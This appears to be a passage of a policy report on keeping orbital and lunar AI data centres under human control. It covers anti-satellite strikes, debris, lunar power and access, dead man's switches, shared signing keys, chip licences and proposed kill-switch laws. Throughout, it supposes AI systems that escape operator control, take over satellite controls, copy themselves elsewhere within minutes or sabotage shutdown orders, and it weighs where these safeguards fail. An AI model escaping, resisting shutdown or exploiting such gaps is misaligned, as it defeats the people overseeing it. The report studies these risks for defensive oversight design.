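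A rich country could build more missiles, and the cost might not stop it. Burdette argues that using missiles against satellites is becoming uneconomical, because a Starlink satellite costs only about $2–6 million. But AI satellites would be more valuable. In Forethought's model, a gigawatt in orbit costs about $35–48 billion over five years, or $9–12 million for each of 4,000 satellites. Destroying them would therefore cost the attacker about as much as the owner would lose. China might also develop cheaper interceptors that aircraft could launch in large salvos.

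Replacement launches could prolong the contest. If an attacker destroys a satellites a day and the operator launches r new ones, the number left after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ − (a − r)t

SpaceX is currently allowed to launch Starship 25 times a year from its Texas site. At 40 satellites a flight, it could replace about 2.7 satellites a day. Against ten intercepts a day, a constellation of 4,000 would then last 18 months, instead of 13 without replacements. At 145 flights a year, Forethought's estimate for all Starship sites, SpaceX could add almost 16 satellites a day, and the constellation would grow despite the attack. If the company were on the attacking government's own soil, the government could forbid the launches.

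Johnston's argument is therefore strong for thousands of separate satellites, but weaker for his own company's long-term design, which uses only 25 docked modules per gigawatt. One interceptor might cripple several modules at once, and an attacker who hit ten modules a day could hit all 25 within three days.

Burdette's results also need care when the aim is to stop an AI system, because he judges satellites by whether enough survive to serve the armed forces. Destroying half of a data centre might be enough to cripple its business. But a single AI1 could run a large model by itself, so stopping a dangerous model completely might require destroying every satellite that holds a copy. The redundancy that protects a useful network in war would also protect a misbehaving AI system, since destroying 99% of 4,000 satellites would still leave 40.

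### Strikes on data centres on the ground

In 2026 Iranian air strikes targeted data centres across West Asia, and in October Ukrainian attacks destroyed several in Russia, as Doyle and Pashankar report.

These attacks show that countries at war already consider computing hardware worth attacking, and that ordinary weapons can destroy it. A one-gigawatt site on the ground might have a dozen large buildings and a few electrical substations. An attacker could probably stop most of its work with a few dozen missiles or drones, and perhaps with far fewer by hitting the substations. Doing the same to a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take about 4,400 anti-satellite missiles. Even if the ground estimate is several times too low, disabling the satellites would take much more effort.

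Air defences can also protect a data centre on the ground, and a government can put its most important servers underground. Doyle and Pashankar point out that governments already protect some server farms this way. Satellites pass over hostile territory every day, and nobody has a proven way to shield one from a missile.

Attacking a satellite kills nobody directly and does not involve entering another country's territory. Leaders might therefore find it easier to order than a strike on a building full of staff. Attacking a satellite would still be a clear use of force under international law, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and could lead to retaliation on the ground.

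Sharing satellites with the armed forces would add to the risk. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who tracks launches and debris, told Doyle and Pashankar that orbital data centres would be "very much military targets" if a military used them to aim its missile defences. Russia has already said that commercial satellites with military uses may be legitimate targets.

### Debris as a reason not to shoot

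Debris could deter a government from attacking even satellites under its own jurisdiction. If SpaceX refused to shut down Starmind (situation C), American missiles could destroy some of the satellites, but fragments from an altitude of 725 km would gradually sink through the orbits of Starlink and the International Space Station. Many imaging satellites, including some that governments depend on, also share sun-synchronous orbits with the planned data centres.

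The danger grows with the number of satellites nearby. *Investigating the risks of debris-generating ASAT tests in the presence of megaconstellations* (2021) makes this point about India's test, which may have produced about 100,000 fragments larger than a millimetre. A fragment has only a small chance of hitting any one satellite, but the chance of hitting something in a large constellation can be considerable. For one fragment inside a band of satellites, the expected number of hits per second is:

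nσv

Here n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, σ the average area each presents, and v the relative speed. Suppose 11,131 satellites of AI1's size share a band 10 km thick at 725 km, close to the number in one of the rings in SpaceX's filing. With σ at 650 m² and v at 10 km/s, a fragment that stayed in the band would hit a satellite about once every three years. Most fragments change altitude as they orbit and might spend only 5% of their time in the band. If so, 3,500 fragments, about as many as China's 2007 test produced, would hit satellites around 60 times a year.

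Petersen and colleagues assume that working satellites would steer clear of 99% of these collisions, leaving fewer than one a year. But nobody can track the smallest fragments well enough to dodge them, and the satellites might have lost the ability to steer. With a hundred such clouds and no steering, the estimate rises to 6,000 hits a year among 11,131 satellites. Many hits would only make a hole in a solar panel, but some would create new debris.

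Debris from an attack could lead to Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which collisions produce fragments that cause more collisions. This possibility weakens Johnston's claim that having many satellites makes them safer, because an attacker might not need to hit every satellite in a crowded ring. It also makes an attack much more harmful to everyone else, because the ring could remain unusable for decades.

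A company that refused an order to shut down could expect the government to know the debris risk of shooting its satellites. A threat to shoot would be believable for a few satellites in a low orbit, where drag clears debris within months or a few years, but much less so for thousands of satellites at 700 to 1,000 km. The government would have good reason to try slower methods that leave no debris, such as forcing the company to hand over its codes or pushing satellites down one at a time.

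Countries' promises about debris would not prevent such an attack. In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, and several other countries followed, but the pledge does not cover using the missiles in an emergency. The UN General Assembly then adopted a resolution against such tests by a wide majority. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

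### Missiles as a deterrent

Leicht thinks countries may need anti-satellite weapons because of orbital AI. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build successively better versions of themselves. If one country started this recklessly, others might fear a decisive loss of power, much as they would fear an unexplained missile launch. The risk that they would attack the data centre might deter the country from trying.

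This works only if other countries can reach the hardware. Any country with long-range missiles can threaten a data centre on the ground, but few can threaten a satellite, and one country might launch satellites faster than its rivals could build weapons to destroy them. Leicht therefore suggests that, if orbital computing becomes widespread, countries should build large numbers of ground-based anti-satellite weapons. Part of the threat would be debris, which could set off a chain reaction of collisions known as Kessler syndrome. The country with the most satellites would lose the most, so even a fairly small country could deter it.

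Leicht makes the case cautiously, calling the weapons "imprecise, escalatory, and sometimes suicidal". He thinks they could make satellites so hard to insure that nobody would put data centres in orbit. Some middle powers might welcome that, since orbital data centres would reduce the value of sites on their territory.

Burdette's results suggest that missiles may be too slow for this plan. The threat of heavy losses might deter a country even if not every satellite could be destroyed, but a country that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might accept those losses. If the dangerous stage lasted weeks and destroying 4,000 satellites took 400 days, missiles could not stop it. Only a nuclear explosion would be fast enough, but a country might not believe that its rival would ruin low Earth orbit for everyone. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2024) argues that large constellations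 make ordinary strikes less rewarding but may not do the same for nuclear strikes.

The other countries would also have to know what the satellites were doing. They could not tell from a data centre's heat whether it was serving customers or improving an AI system, so a government could attack a harmless constellation by mistake, or wait too long because it was unsure. The most dangerous work might happen on the ground, where companies would probably still train frontier models.

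The Federation of American Scientists argues that a destructive test is a poor way to put pressure on one rival, because the fragments also endanger allies, neutral countries and the country that fired. The same is true of a strike, and more so of Leicht's mutual Kessler syndrome. But the federation is arguing against tests, not the weapons themselves. It says countries can prove their missiles through missile-defence trials and simulations, so they could build the arsenal Leicht describes without creating debris in advance.

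The threat would work best against a country with many satellites and a functioning government that fears losing them. It would not deter an AI system that had taken over its operator's controls and did not care about the satellites' other uses. It also would not reliably restrain a country with little in orbit. Doyle and Pashankar note that such a country might be more willing to fire first.

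## How does hardware on the Moon compare?

No AI data centre exists on the Moon, and the only data-centre hardware to have landed there was a small test device. Larger projects are only plans, and some of those are closer to conjecture. The Moon is still a useful comparison with low Earth orbit because it is much further away but has long nights, fixed sites and a treaty that lets other states visit.

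### What has reached the Moon

Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company, wants to store backups of its customers' data on the Moon. Its first payload landed in February 2024 on Odysseus, a lander built by the American company Intuitive Machines. Data Center Frontier's *Lonestar Data Makes it to the Moon on IM-1 Lunar Lander* describes the payload as a small storage device, but Lightwave's *Lonestar Data Holdings set to launch first moon-based data center* (2025) calls it a "virtual data center", which probably means software on the lander's own computer.

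The next payload, Freedom, was a separate piece of hardware about the size of a hardcover book, according to Gazeta's *Os planos para colocar data centers na Lua*. It launched on 26 February 2025 on Athena, another Intuitive Machines lander. FOX Business' *Data centers in outer space emerge as solution* reports that Freedom sent video, documents and AI analysis results back to Earth during the flight.

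Athena landed on its side in a freezing crater near the south pole on 6 March, and Intuitive Machines declared it dead the next day. *Lunar data center intact despite lunar lander's botched landing* (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, 2025) reports Lonestar's claim that Freedom was the only payload to survive. NASA still received 250 megabytes of data from the mission, so other instruments worked at least briefly. Whether Freedom survived makes little difference, because the dead lander can't supply it with power or a radio link.

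Lonestar now plans data centres in lunar orbit by 2028 and on the surface by the early 2030s. It also signed an agreement with a NASA research centre to study lunar storage and computing, according to Lonestar Data Holdings' *Lonestar signs NASA Space Act Agreement* (2026). But in December 2026, Florida's space development agency, Space Florida, bought storage in orbit from the company, DeVine's *Why Florida is sending critical government records into outer space* (2026) reports.

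Starcloud has the most concrete plan for AI computing near the Moon. Firefly Aerospace, an American space company, will carry a Starcloud processor into lunar orbit no earlier than 2028. The processor, a demonstration that will not land, will analyse images from the spacecraft's cameras and send the results to Earth.

Elon Musk's plans are much larger but much less developed. In August 2026 he said SpaceX would build factories on the Moon, partly with robots, to make solar panels and radiators for Starmind satellites. The factories would also let SpaceX build a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches satellites without rockets. SpaceX has given no detailed plan for the robots, according to The Indian Express' *SpaceX plans to build factories on the Moon, says Elon Musk*.

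In October, Musk added that a mass driver on the Moon could launch a petawatt of AI satellites a year, as The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute* reports. That would be four billion satellites a year at 250 kW each, so the figure is conjecture. SpaceX's nearer-term goal is a share of $10 billion in NASA contracts for a lunar base, according to *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

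### Sending the order to stop

The Moon is on average 384,400 km away, so a command takes:

384,400 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 1.28 s

The operator would see the result about 2.6 seconds after sending the order. That delay makes steering a robot by hand awkward but does not hinder a shutdown.

Distance also weakens the signal. A radio signal from the same antenna is about 148,000 times weaker at the Moon than at a satellite 1,000 km away (384.4²), so operators need large dishes or precise lasers. These requirements make it harder for a defiant company to keep a secret ground station. A portable Starlink terminal could keep a few people in touch with an orbital data centre, but it cannot reach the Moon unless another satellite relays the signal. A laser station would be easier to hide than a large dish, but clouds can block the beam. In 2013 NASA used a laser station to receive 622 megabits per second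 from lunar orbit.

The near side of the Moon always faces the Earth, so three ground stations spread around the world could stay in constant contact with a site there. The beam from a 34 m dish is roughly 500 km wide at the Moon, so one message could reach every computer at the site. Backup radio might take hours to reach every satellite in a large constellation.

A site on the far side never has a view of the Earth, so it needs a relay satellite. China has used relays for its far-side landers since 2018, and Firefly Aerospace plans a far-side mission. Whoever controls the relay can cut the site off from users on Earth. But if the relay fails, the operator cannot send a stop order, and the computers fall back on their own safe mode and timers.

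Sites at the south pole have a milder version of this problem. From the pole, the Earth is above the horizon for about two weeks of each month and below it for the rest, so computers there would also need a relay for constant contact. NASA wants its Moon Base in that region, according to *NASA Calls for Proposals to Accelerate Lunar Surface Technologies* (Low, 2026).

### The lunar night

At most places on the Moon, the Sun sets for about 14 Earth days at a time. Computers that run on solar power then stop unless they have stored enough energy. For a rack that draws 250 kW, a night of 14.75 days takes:

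250 kW × 354 h = 88,500 kWh

Batteries that hold 0.2 kWh per kilogram would weigh about 440 tonnes, about 120 times as much as a complete AI1 satellite. Eight GPUs, enough to comfortably run a one-terabyte model, would still need about 50 tonnes of batteries. Universe Today's *The 2030 Race for a Moon Reactor* also describes batteries as too heavy to ship for a lunar base.

Night therefore shuts down solar-powered computers without a command. If an operator went bankrupt and abandoned a solar-powered site (situation D), its computers would stop within about two weeks, while a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit could keep computing for years. Two weeks is far too slow for an emergency, though, and the computers might restart after sunrise. The surface cools to about −170 °C at night, which can ruin electronics, but Japan's SLIM lander, which was not designed to survive even one lunar night, restarted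 after three in 2024.

An operator could avoid most of the darkness by building near a pole. The Moon's axis is almost upright, so the Sun circles close to the horizon there, and a few high ridges have sunlight for most of the year. Other countries want these sites too, so a data centre on one would have neighbours and be easy to find.

A nuclear reactor would supply power through the lunar night. NASA is seeking companies to design Lunar Reactor-1, which is to produce 20 kW for at least five years and be ready for launch by 2030, according to Lam's *NASA Seeks Partners to Design First Nuclear Reactor for the Moon* (2026). Proposals are due on 21 December 2026. The chosen companies will then have 18 months to build and test a prototype without nuclear fuel, according to UA.News' *NASA announces tender for 20-kilowatt lunar reactor*.

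In August 2025 the US government wanted a 100 kW lunar reactor by 2030, but in April 2026 a White House memorandum cut the minimum to 20 kW and left the larger reactor for later. The 2030 date may also slip, because the reactor will probably use a type of enriched uranium that no American supplier yet produces commercially. One supplier expects new production in 2029. Musto reports in *NASA commits to nuclear reactor on the moon by 2030* that the nuclear analyst Joseph Cirincione has pointed out that NASA once promised a lunar reactor by 2026.

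Even if Lunar Reactor-1 arrives on time, it could run only about five of the 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack, and that would leave no power for the base. Generating a gigawatt would take 50,000 such reactors. Through at least the 2030s, NASA's programme could support a small AI system on the Moon but not a large data centre.

The reactor's design would both help and hinder control of the computers. NASA wants it to work with minimal contact with Earth and to keep running after any single failure, so losing the link to Earth would not cut the computers' power. But the reactor has to stand well away from people because of its radiation, and NASA's illustration shows cables running across the surface to the base. If NASA ran the reactor and a company ran the computers, NASA could disconnect the company as a utility can on Earth, but it would lose that advantage if the company owned both.

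### Getting there

BigDATAwire (2025) put Athena's journey to the Moon at five days, but the lander touched down eight days after launch. Preparing a mission takes far longer. Starcloud announced its agreement in September 2026 for a flight in 2028 at the earliest, on a spacecraft that Firefly was already planning. A government would probably need years to send a robot to switch off a lunar computer, unless it already had a robot on the Moon.

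Once a spacecraft has landed nearby, hardware on the Moon is easier to disable than hardware in orbit because it cannot dodge or tumble. In November 1969 the crew of Apollo 12 landed about 160 m from Surveyor 3, an American probe that had been on the Moon for two and a half years, walked over to it and cut off its camera to take home. A technician at a future base could similarly open a breaker by hand. A crew might disconnect a gigawatt site by cutting a few main cables, whereas disconnecting a gigawatt of hardware in orbit would take 4,000 separate captures.

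Every lunar site would also depend on deliveries. Starship must refuel in Earth orbit before flying to the Moon, and NASA's plan to land astronauts in 2028 depends on 15 Starship launches, according to Lapointe (2026), in *NASA's Moon Plan Depends on 15 Starship Launches. There's Just One Problem*. A government that restricts launches could therefore halt the growth of a lunar project more easily than that of an orbital one, but computers already installed would keep running. Musk's factories would make the restriction even less effective, though chips would probably be among the last parts that anyone could make on the Moon.

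### The right to visit and the ban on weapons

A state keeps jurisdiction over its registered hardware on the Moon, as it does in orbit, so courts could put the same pressure on the operator. Lonestar's founder, Chris Stott, uses this as a selling point, describing lunar storage as "off-planet but in-country".

For outsiders, the law on the Moon differs more from the law in orbit. Under Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty, "all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles" on the Moon "shall be open to representatives of other States Parties" "on a basis of reciprocity". Visitors must give "reasonable advance notice" so that both sides can consult, take safety precautions and avoid disturbing the facility's normal work. The treaty contains no such right for satellites. Article XII covers only hardware on the Moon and other celestial bodies, so it would not open Starcloud's processor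 in lunar orbit to visitors either.

This helps when the hardware belongs to another state (situation E), but only to a limited extent. Access is reciprocal, so a state that closes its own installations probably cannot insist on seeing others', and it is unclear what a state with nothing on the Moon could offer in return. The article also does not specify whether visitors may examine a computer's memory. Advance notice would give the operator time to delete a model or send it elsewhere. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 is much stronger, since it gives inspectors complete freedom of access at any time.

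Inspectors would also need a way to reach the Moon, where nobody has walked since 1972. Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, warned in 2025 that the first country to build a lunar reactor could declare a "keep-out" zone around it. The Outer Space Treaty bars claims of territory, but the reactor's radiation would give its owner a plausible safety reason to delay or shorten an inspection.

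According to Defense Daily, Article IV bars states from stationing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction anywhere in space. On the Moon, states must act "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and the article forbids military bases and "the testing of any type of weapons". A military data centre could therefore be lawful in Earth orbit but unlawful on the Moon. The testing ban would also make it illegal for a government to practise an attack on lunar hardware, but it does not mention weapons that a state tests elsewhere and later fires at the Moon.

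### Finding and attacking a lunar site

No country is known to have tested an anti-satellite weapon at lunar distance. The missiles tested so far reach targets in low Earth orbit within minutes, while an attack on the Moon would need a much larger rocket and several days. In that time, the owner could save the AI system by sending it to Earth. A one-terabyte model would take about 3.6 hours to send at 622 megabits per second.

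Lasers on the ground would be useless against hardware on the Moon. The beam from a one-metre mirror would be about 2.4 m wide at 1,000 km but about 940 m wide at the Moon. At that width, a 100 kW laser would light its target about one ten-thousandth as strongly as the Sun does.

A crashing spacecraft could do serious damage, however. An object falling from far away hits the Moon at 2.4 km/s or more, because there is no air to slow it. In 2009 NASA deliberately crashed a spent rocket stage weighing about 2.3 tonnes into a crater near the south pole to look for water. At 2.5 km/s, it carried:

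½ × 2,300 kg × (2,500 m/s)² ≈ 7.2 GJ

That is about the energy of 1.7 tonnes of TNT. The experiment shows that a space agency can hit a chosen area on the Moon without a warhead, although it was not a weapons test.

Tracking a spacecraft on its way to the Moon is difficult because an object near the Moon returns about 20 billion times less radar signal than the same object 1,000 km away. A fixed site on the surface is easier to find. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter photographed the Athena lander in its crater within a day of the landing, and Firefly plans to sell detailed images from lunar orbit.

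An operator could bury the computers under a few metres of lunar soil to protect them from radiation and perhaps from attack, but a solar-powered site would have to keep its panels and radiators on the surface. At the panel area estimated for AI1, a gigawatt would need about 5 km² of panels. A reactor would make the site smaller, but the chips would still need surface radiators because lunar soil conducts heat very badly. At night, a radiator at 49 °C would give off about 100 times as much heat per square metre as the frozen ground, so an infrared camera in lunar orbit could detect even a modest data centre.

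Attacking hardware on the Moon would also do less harm to others than attacking satellites at 725 km. Most fragments would fall back to the surface, though with no air to slow them, they could travel far enough to endanger a nearby base. The risk of debris would therefore do less to deter an attack, unless astronauts lived close by.

### Harder or easier than orbit

This section compares a lunar site with a large constellation in low Earth orbit, assuming the site gets its chips and spare parts from Earth.

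| Means of control | On the Moon | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order from the operator | About as easy on the near side, harder on the far side | The far side depends on a relay |
| Loss of power | Easier at most solar sites, harder with a reactor | Night lasts two weeks |
| Ban on launches | Easier for new hardware | Each delivery may need many launches |
| Inspection | Easier in law, slower in practice | Article XII, but a long journey |
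| Court order to the operator | The same | The state of registry keeps jurisdiction |
| Physical seizure | Slower to begin, easier to finish | One fixed site instead of thousands of satellites |
| Attack | Slower, but with far fewer targets | Days of travel and no tested weapon |

An AI system that could do serious harm within days would be harder to stop by force on the Moon than in orbit, because nobody could get there in time. Over several years, a system on the Moon looks easier to stop, since it would run at a few fixed sites that depend on rockets from Earth. Factories and reactors on the Moon could reverse that, but the first reactor is still at the request-for-proposals stage and the factories are only an ambition.

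## Can safeguards built in before launch replace physical access?

Safeguards built into a satellite before launch could replace much of what a technician with physical access can do on the ground. They would help most when an AI system has escaped its operator's control (situation B) or when the operator no longer exists (D). If the operator refuses to stop the system (C), they work only if someone outside the company holds some of the keys. If the satellite belongs to another state (E), that state has to agree to them first.

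Leicht argues that no government should let companies put AI chips in orbit without an "ironclad remote oversight and kill switch system" that the government controls. He thinks a law passed later would not help if officials could no longer reach the AI agents already running. He also suggests a dead man's switch, which stops the computers unless permission to continue arrives at set intervals, so a constellation that cut its links to Earth could not go on improving itself with nobody in charge. He adds that the United States and China would need similar technology anyway to enforce a treaty on AI.

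His argument about timing is stronger for hardware than for software. If an operator replaces a fifth of its satellites each year, a rule that covers only new launches leaves 80% of the fleet without a hardware switch after one year and takes five years to reach all of it. A simple dead man's switch in software needs only a countdown in the bus computer and a way to cut the payload's power. Satellites normally have both, so an operator could add the switch to satellites already in orbit, though it could not add a second receiver or different chips.

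| Safeguard | Situations in which it helps | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Independent power cut-off | B, and C or D if an outsider holds a key | The wiring, the receiver and the switch |
| Dead man's switch | B and D, and C if an outsider signs the permission | The onboard clock and whoever signs |
| Shared keys | C, and E by agreement | Key holders who are independent of each other |
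| Chip-level limits | B and C, and E for exported chips | The chip's manufacturer |
| Automatic deorbiting | D | The timer and the thrusters |

Situation A is missing because an operator whose system obeys only has to send the ordinary command.

### A power cut-off that the AI cannot reach

A fully independent cut-off has its own antenna, receiver, decoder and small battery, and no data connection to the AI computers. When it receives a valid order, it cuts power to the payload by opening switches on the power lines. The switches stay open until a signed order closes them. The nearest equivalent on the ground is the emergency power-off button in a computer room.

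Nobody can repair the switch in orbit, so engineers have to plan for two opposite faults. A switch that sticks closed leaves the AI running, and one that opens by mistake and stays open ends the satellite's useful life. Suppose each fault has a 1% chance of happening during the satellite's life. If the current has to pass through two switches in series, either can stop it, so the shutdown fails only if both stick. The chance of that is 0.01², or 0.01%. But adding the second switch also doubles the chance of a mistaken shutdown. Engineers can reduce both risks by using two parallel power lines with two switches each, where either line alone can run the computers.

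| Arrangement | Satellites out of 4,000 that would not switch off | Satellites that would lose power by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 40 | 40 |
| Two in series | 0.4 | about 80 |
| Two parallel lines, two switches on each | 0.8 | about 1.6 |

These figures hold only if faults occur independently. A design error would affect every satellite in the same way, so extra copies of the same switch would not help.

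Regular tests would show whether the switches still work. To test each of 4,000 satellites once a year, an operator would have to switch off about 11 a day. If each test took an hour, the constellation would lose only about 0.01% of its computing time.

The cut-off works well in situation B because the AI system has no connection to the cut-off. In situation C, it works only if someone outside the company has both a key and an antenna. After a bankruptcy, it works only if somebody has inherited the key and decides to use it.

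### A dead man's switch in numbers

A dead man's switch stops the computers unless the operator keeps acting to let them run. The operator regularly sends a short signed message with a number and an expiry time. A small device on the satellite can check the signature but cannot create one. If the message is genuine and newer than the last one, the device restarts its countdown. If the countdown reaches zero, the device cuts the payload's power and leaves the bus running.

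Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the operator sends a new one every few minutes. If an AI system takes over the satellites and blocks all messages from Earth, it can run for at most another day. The same limit applies if the operator goes bankrupt and everyone leaves. But any outage longer than a day also stops a satellite whose AI system is working properly.

How often that happens depends on how long outages last, and nobody has that data for orbital data centres. For illustration, the table assumes that each satellite has one outage a year lasting more than an hour, and that outages ten times as long are ten times as rare. If a permission lasts T hours, each satellite then has 1/T false stops a year. The middle column shows how much computing an uncontrolled system using all 288,000 GPUs of a one-gigawatt constellation could do before the switch acted.

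| Permission lasts | GPU-hours before the stop | False stops a year among 4,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.29 million | 4,000 |
| 6 hours | 1.7 million | about 670 |
| 24 hours | 6.9 million | about 170 |
| 7 days | 48 million | about 24 |
| 30 days | 207 million | about 6 |

An operator could choose the interval by comparing the costs of the two errors. Let p be the yearly chance of losing control, h the damage per hour, N the number of satellites and c the cost of one false stop. The expected cost per year is:

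phT + Nc/T

It is lowest when:

T = √(Nc/ph)

At Forethought's prices, a satellite costs about $10 million over five years, so a false stop that wastes a day of computing costs about $5,500. If an uncontrolled system did $100 million of damage a day and the chance of losing control were 1 in 1,000 a year, the best interval would be about 73 hours, or about 7 hours if the chance were 1 in 10. Both the damage and the chance are guesses, but the interval depends on the square root of each, so a hundredfold error in either changes it only tenfold.

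The formula also assumes that damage grows steadily, but the worst damage might come early. Over a fast link, an AI system could copy itself to another computer within minutes, and none of the intervals in the table is short enough to prevent that. A dead man's switch is therefore much better at preventing months of unsupervised computing than at preventing an escape, which people would have to stop with an ordinary command or by cutting the links.

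Very short intervals also create a risk that a single outage will shut down every satellite. In July 2025 a software failure interrupted Starlink's service around the world for about two and a half hours. If a similar failure blocked the permissions, a one-hour switch would shut down the whole constellation, while a six-hour switch would leave it running.

The command-loss timer described earlier is the same kind of countdown, but when it expires, the satellite tries to stay alive and restore contact. A satellite can use both a command-loss timer to protect the bus and a dead man's switch to control the payload.

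The television satellite Galaxy 15 did not respond to its controllers for 262 days in 2010. A switch that turned off its payload after 24 hours without contact would have done so on 6 April, before the satellite drifted towards others. It would also have cut off customers whose service was still working.

How well the switch works depends on who signs the permissions. If a server signs them automatically, the satellites keep running as long as the server does, even if no one is supervising them. A person should therefore have to approve the next batch at least once a day. If that person works for a regulator, the switch also covers situation C. The satellites would stop within a day of the government refusing to sign, so it would not have to find a ground station or capture anything.

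### Sharing the keys

Giving one official that power would create a new danger, so several parties could share the signing key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, but a line through only one known point could cross the vertical axis anywhere. If the secret is the crossing point and each person holds a different point on the line, any two people can find the secret, while one person alone learns nothing about it. Curves of a higher degree can make the method require three or more people. In modern versions, each holder signs separately and a computer combines the results, so the full key never exists in one place.

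Suppose five parties hold shares, for example the operator, a regulator, a court, an insurer and an allied government. The number of signatures needed for each permission determines how many refusals stop the computers. The last column is calculated assuming that each party independently fails to sign on 1% of days, through illness or a broken computer, and that each permission lasts one day.

| Signatures needed | Refusals that stop the system | Accidental stops |
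|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | About one in 280 years |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | About one in 3 years |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | About 18 a year |

A threshold of four of five seems reasonable. A company could not keep its satellites running with only two allies, and a single hostile or careless party could not stop them. The parties could also set a higher threshold for restarting the computers than for stopping them, since a mistaken restart might be more dangerous than a mistaken stop.

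Shared keys are also the only one of these devices that could deal properly with situation E. Under a treaty, the United States and China could each hold a necessary share of the key for the other's satellites, so that either could halt a dangerous project. But each could then also shut down its rival's computers during a crisis, and neither would be likely to accept that for satellites that serve its armed forces.

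### Limits inside the chips

Each AI chip can also contain a small security processor that checks a signed licence and slows or stops the main processor when the licence runs out. Policy researchers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms, and Leicht wants them perfected before large launches begin.

The licence can cover a fixed number of operations instead of a period of time, so the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. A chip that performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, a round figure for a modern AI chip, does about 8.6 × 10²⁰ a day. A licence for that many operations would last one day at full load and five days at 20%.

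Another limit would cap how fast a chip can exchange data with chips on other satellites. Training a large model needs far more of this traffic than inference does, so a cap could let a constellation serve customers but not train a new frontier model. This would only partly address Leicht's concern about self-improvement, because AI agents could still do research on the satellites and have the new model trained on the ground.

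A rack with 72 limited GPUs effectively has 72 switches, so one faulty switch matters little. If American companies exported only chips that needed regular licences, the US government would also keep some control over those chips in other countries' satellites, though not over chips that China makes itself.

These safeguards depend on the manufacturer, which holds the keys and writes the firmware. SpaceX plans to make its own chips, which would be a problem because it might then issue licences to itself. Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in chips in August 2025, arguing that they would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit.

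### Automatic deorbiting

A satellite could also be programmed to leave orbit after a long period without contact. This would mainly help with abandoned hardware, because even a controlled descent is far too slow for an emergency. If the satellite stopped steering at 725 km and tumbled, drag would take about four or five years to bring it down, though its computers would probably stop within hours.

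A false alarm would destroy a satellite worth about $10 million, so the timer that starts the descent should run much longer than the one that cuts the payload's power. The satellite might cut the power after one day without commands and begin its descent after 60 days. A week would be too short for the descent timer, because controllers once went that long without sending commands to Voyager 2.

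SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to move its satellites above 600 km into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead of letting them burn up, according to HeadTopics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*. The FCC postponed its decision because SpaceX had not provided enough information. The article is not very reliable, since its headline confuses SpaceX with its competitor OneWeb. If the report is correct, some retired satellites would survive with their chips and drives on board, and only passivation would keep the computers off.

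### What the law asks for

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, is the closest thing to a general off-switch law in the United States. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It covers models whose development used more than $100 million of computing, at companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

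The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a model after a "covered incident". Examples include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown order, or unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime.

The company, not the department, would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency. The bill could therefore help in situation B by making companies prepare, but in situation C it relies on fines of up to $20 million a day. A one-gigawatt orbital data centre costs $35–48 billion over five years, or $19–26 million a day, so the maximum fine would roughly double the company's costs. That would ruin an ordinary business, but it might not deter a company that believed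 it was close to superintelligence.

After an order, officials would have to check that the company had obeyed, "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". The bill lets them choose among these methods. Because they could not inspect a satellite on site, they would have to rely largely on the operator's telemetry and on visits to its control centre. The bill does not require an inspection before an incident to confirm that the shutdown works. For satellites, such an inspection would be most useful before launch, the only time inspectors can open the hardware.

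The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the bill's detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), so officials could still add such a check. The rules would also have to address the bill's requirement to preserve a model's weights after an order. Cutting the payload's power leaves the weights on the satellite's drives, but if the satellite is deorbited, the weights are lost unless the company has another copy.

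The bill does not mention satellites and might miss some orbital data centres. A company that only rented out computing hardware might not count as operating the AI system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. A model that a company kept for its own research, the case Leicht fears most, might therefore fall outside the bill.

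In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to introduce it again. Its chances may then improve, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu will be one of their leaders.

Another bill, the Frontier Act, would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency develop ways to find and control AI agents. WLRN's descriptions of these bills mention no hardware cut-off.

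The Starmind licence does not appear to require a computing cut-off either. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* summarises its conditions as spectrum limits, interference protection, and deadlines. The FCC could still try to require a cut-off in later licences, though Mondaq's *Bringing Order to Orbit* reports open questions about how far the agency's powers extend beyond radio. The FCC has accepted three more applications, the largest for about 100,000 satellites, according to Mondaq's *Not Just Science Fiction*.

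### Objections to a government switch

Discussing the AI Kill Switch Act in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US free-market think tank, calls a mandatory kill switch "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". The article compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which Congress abandoned partly because people feared for free speech. A government could similarly misuse a kill switch for orbital data centres, for example to silence a company that served its critics.

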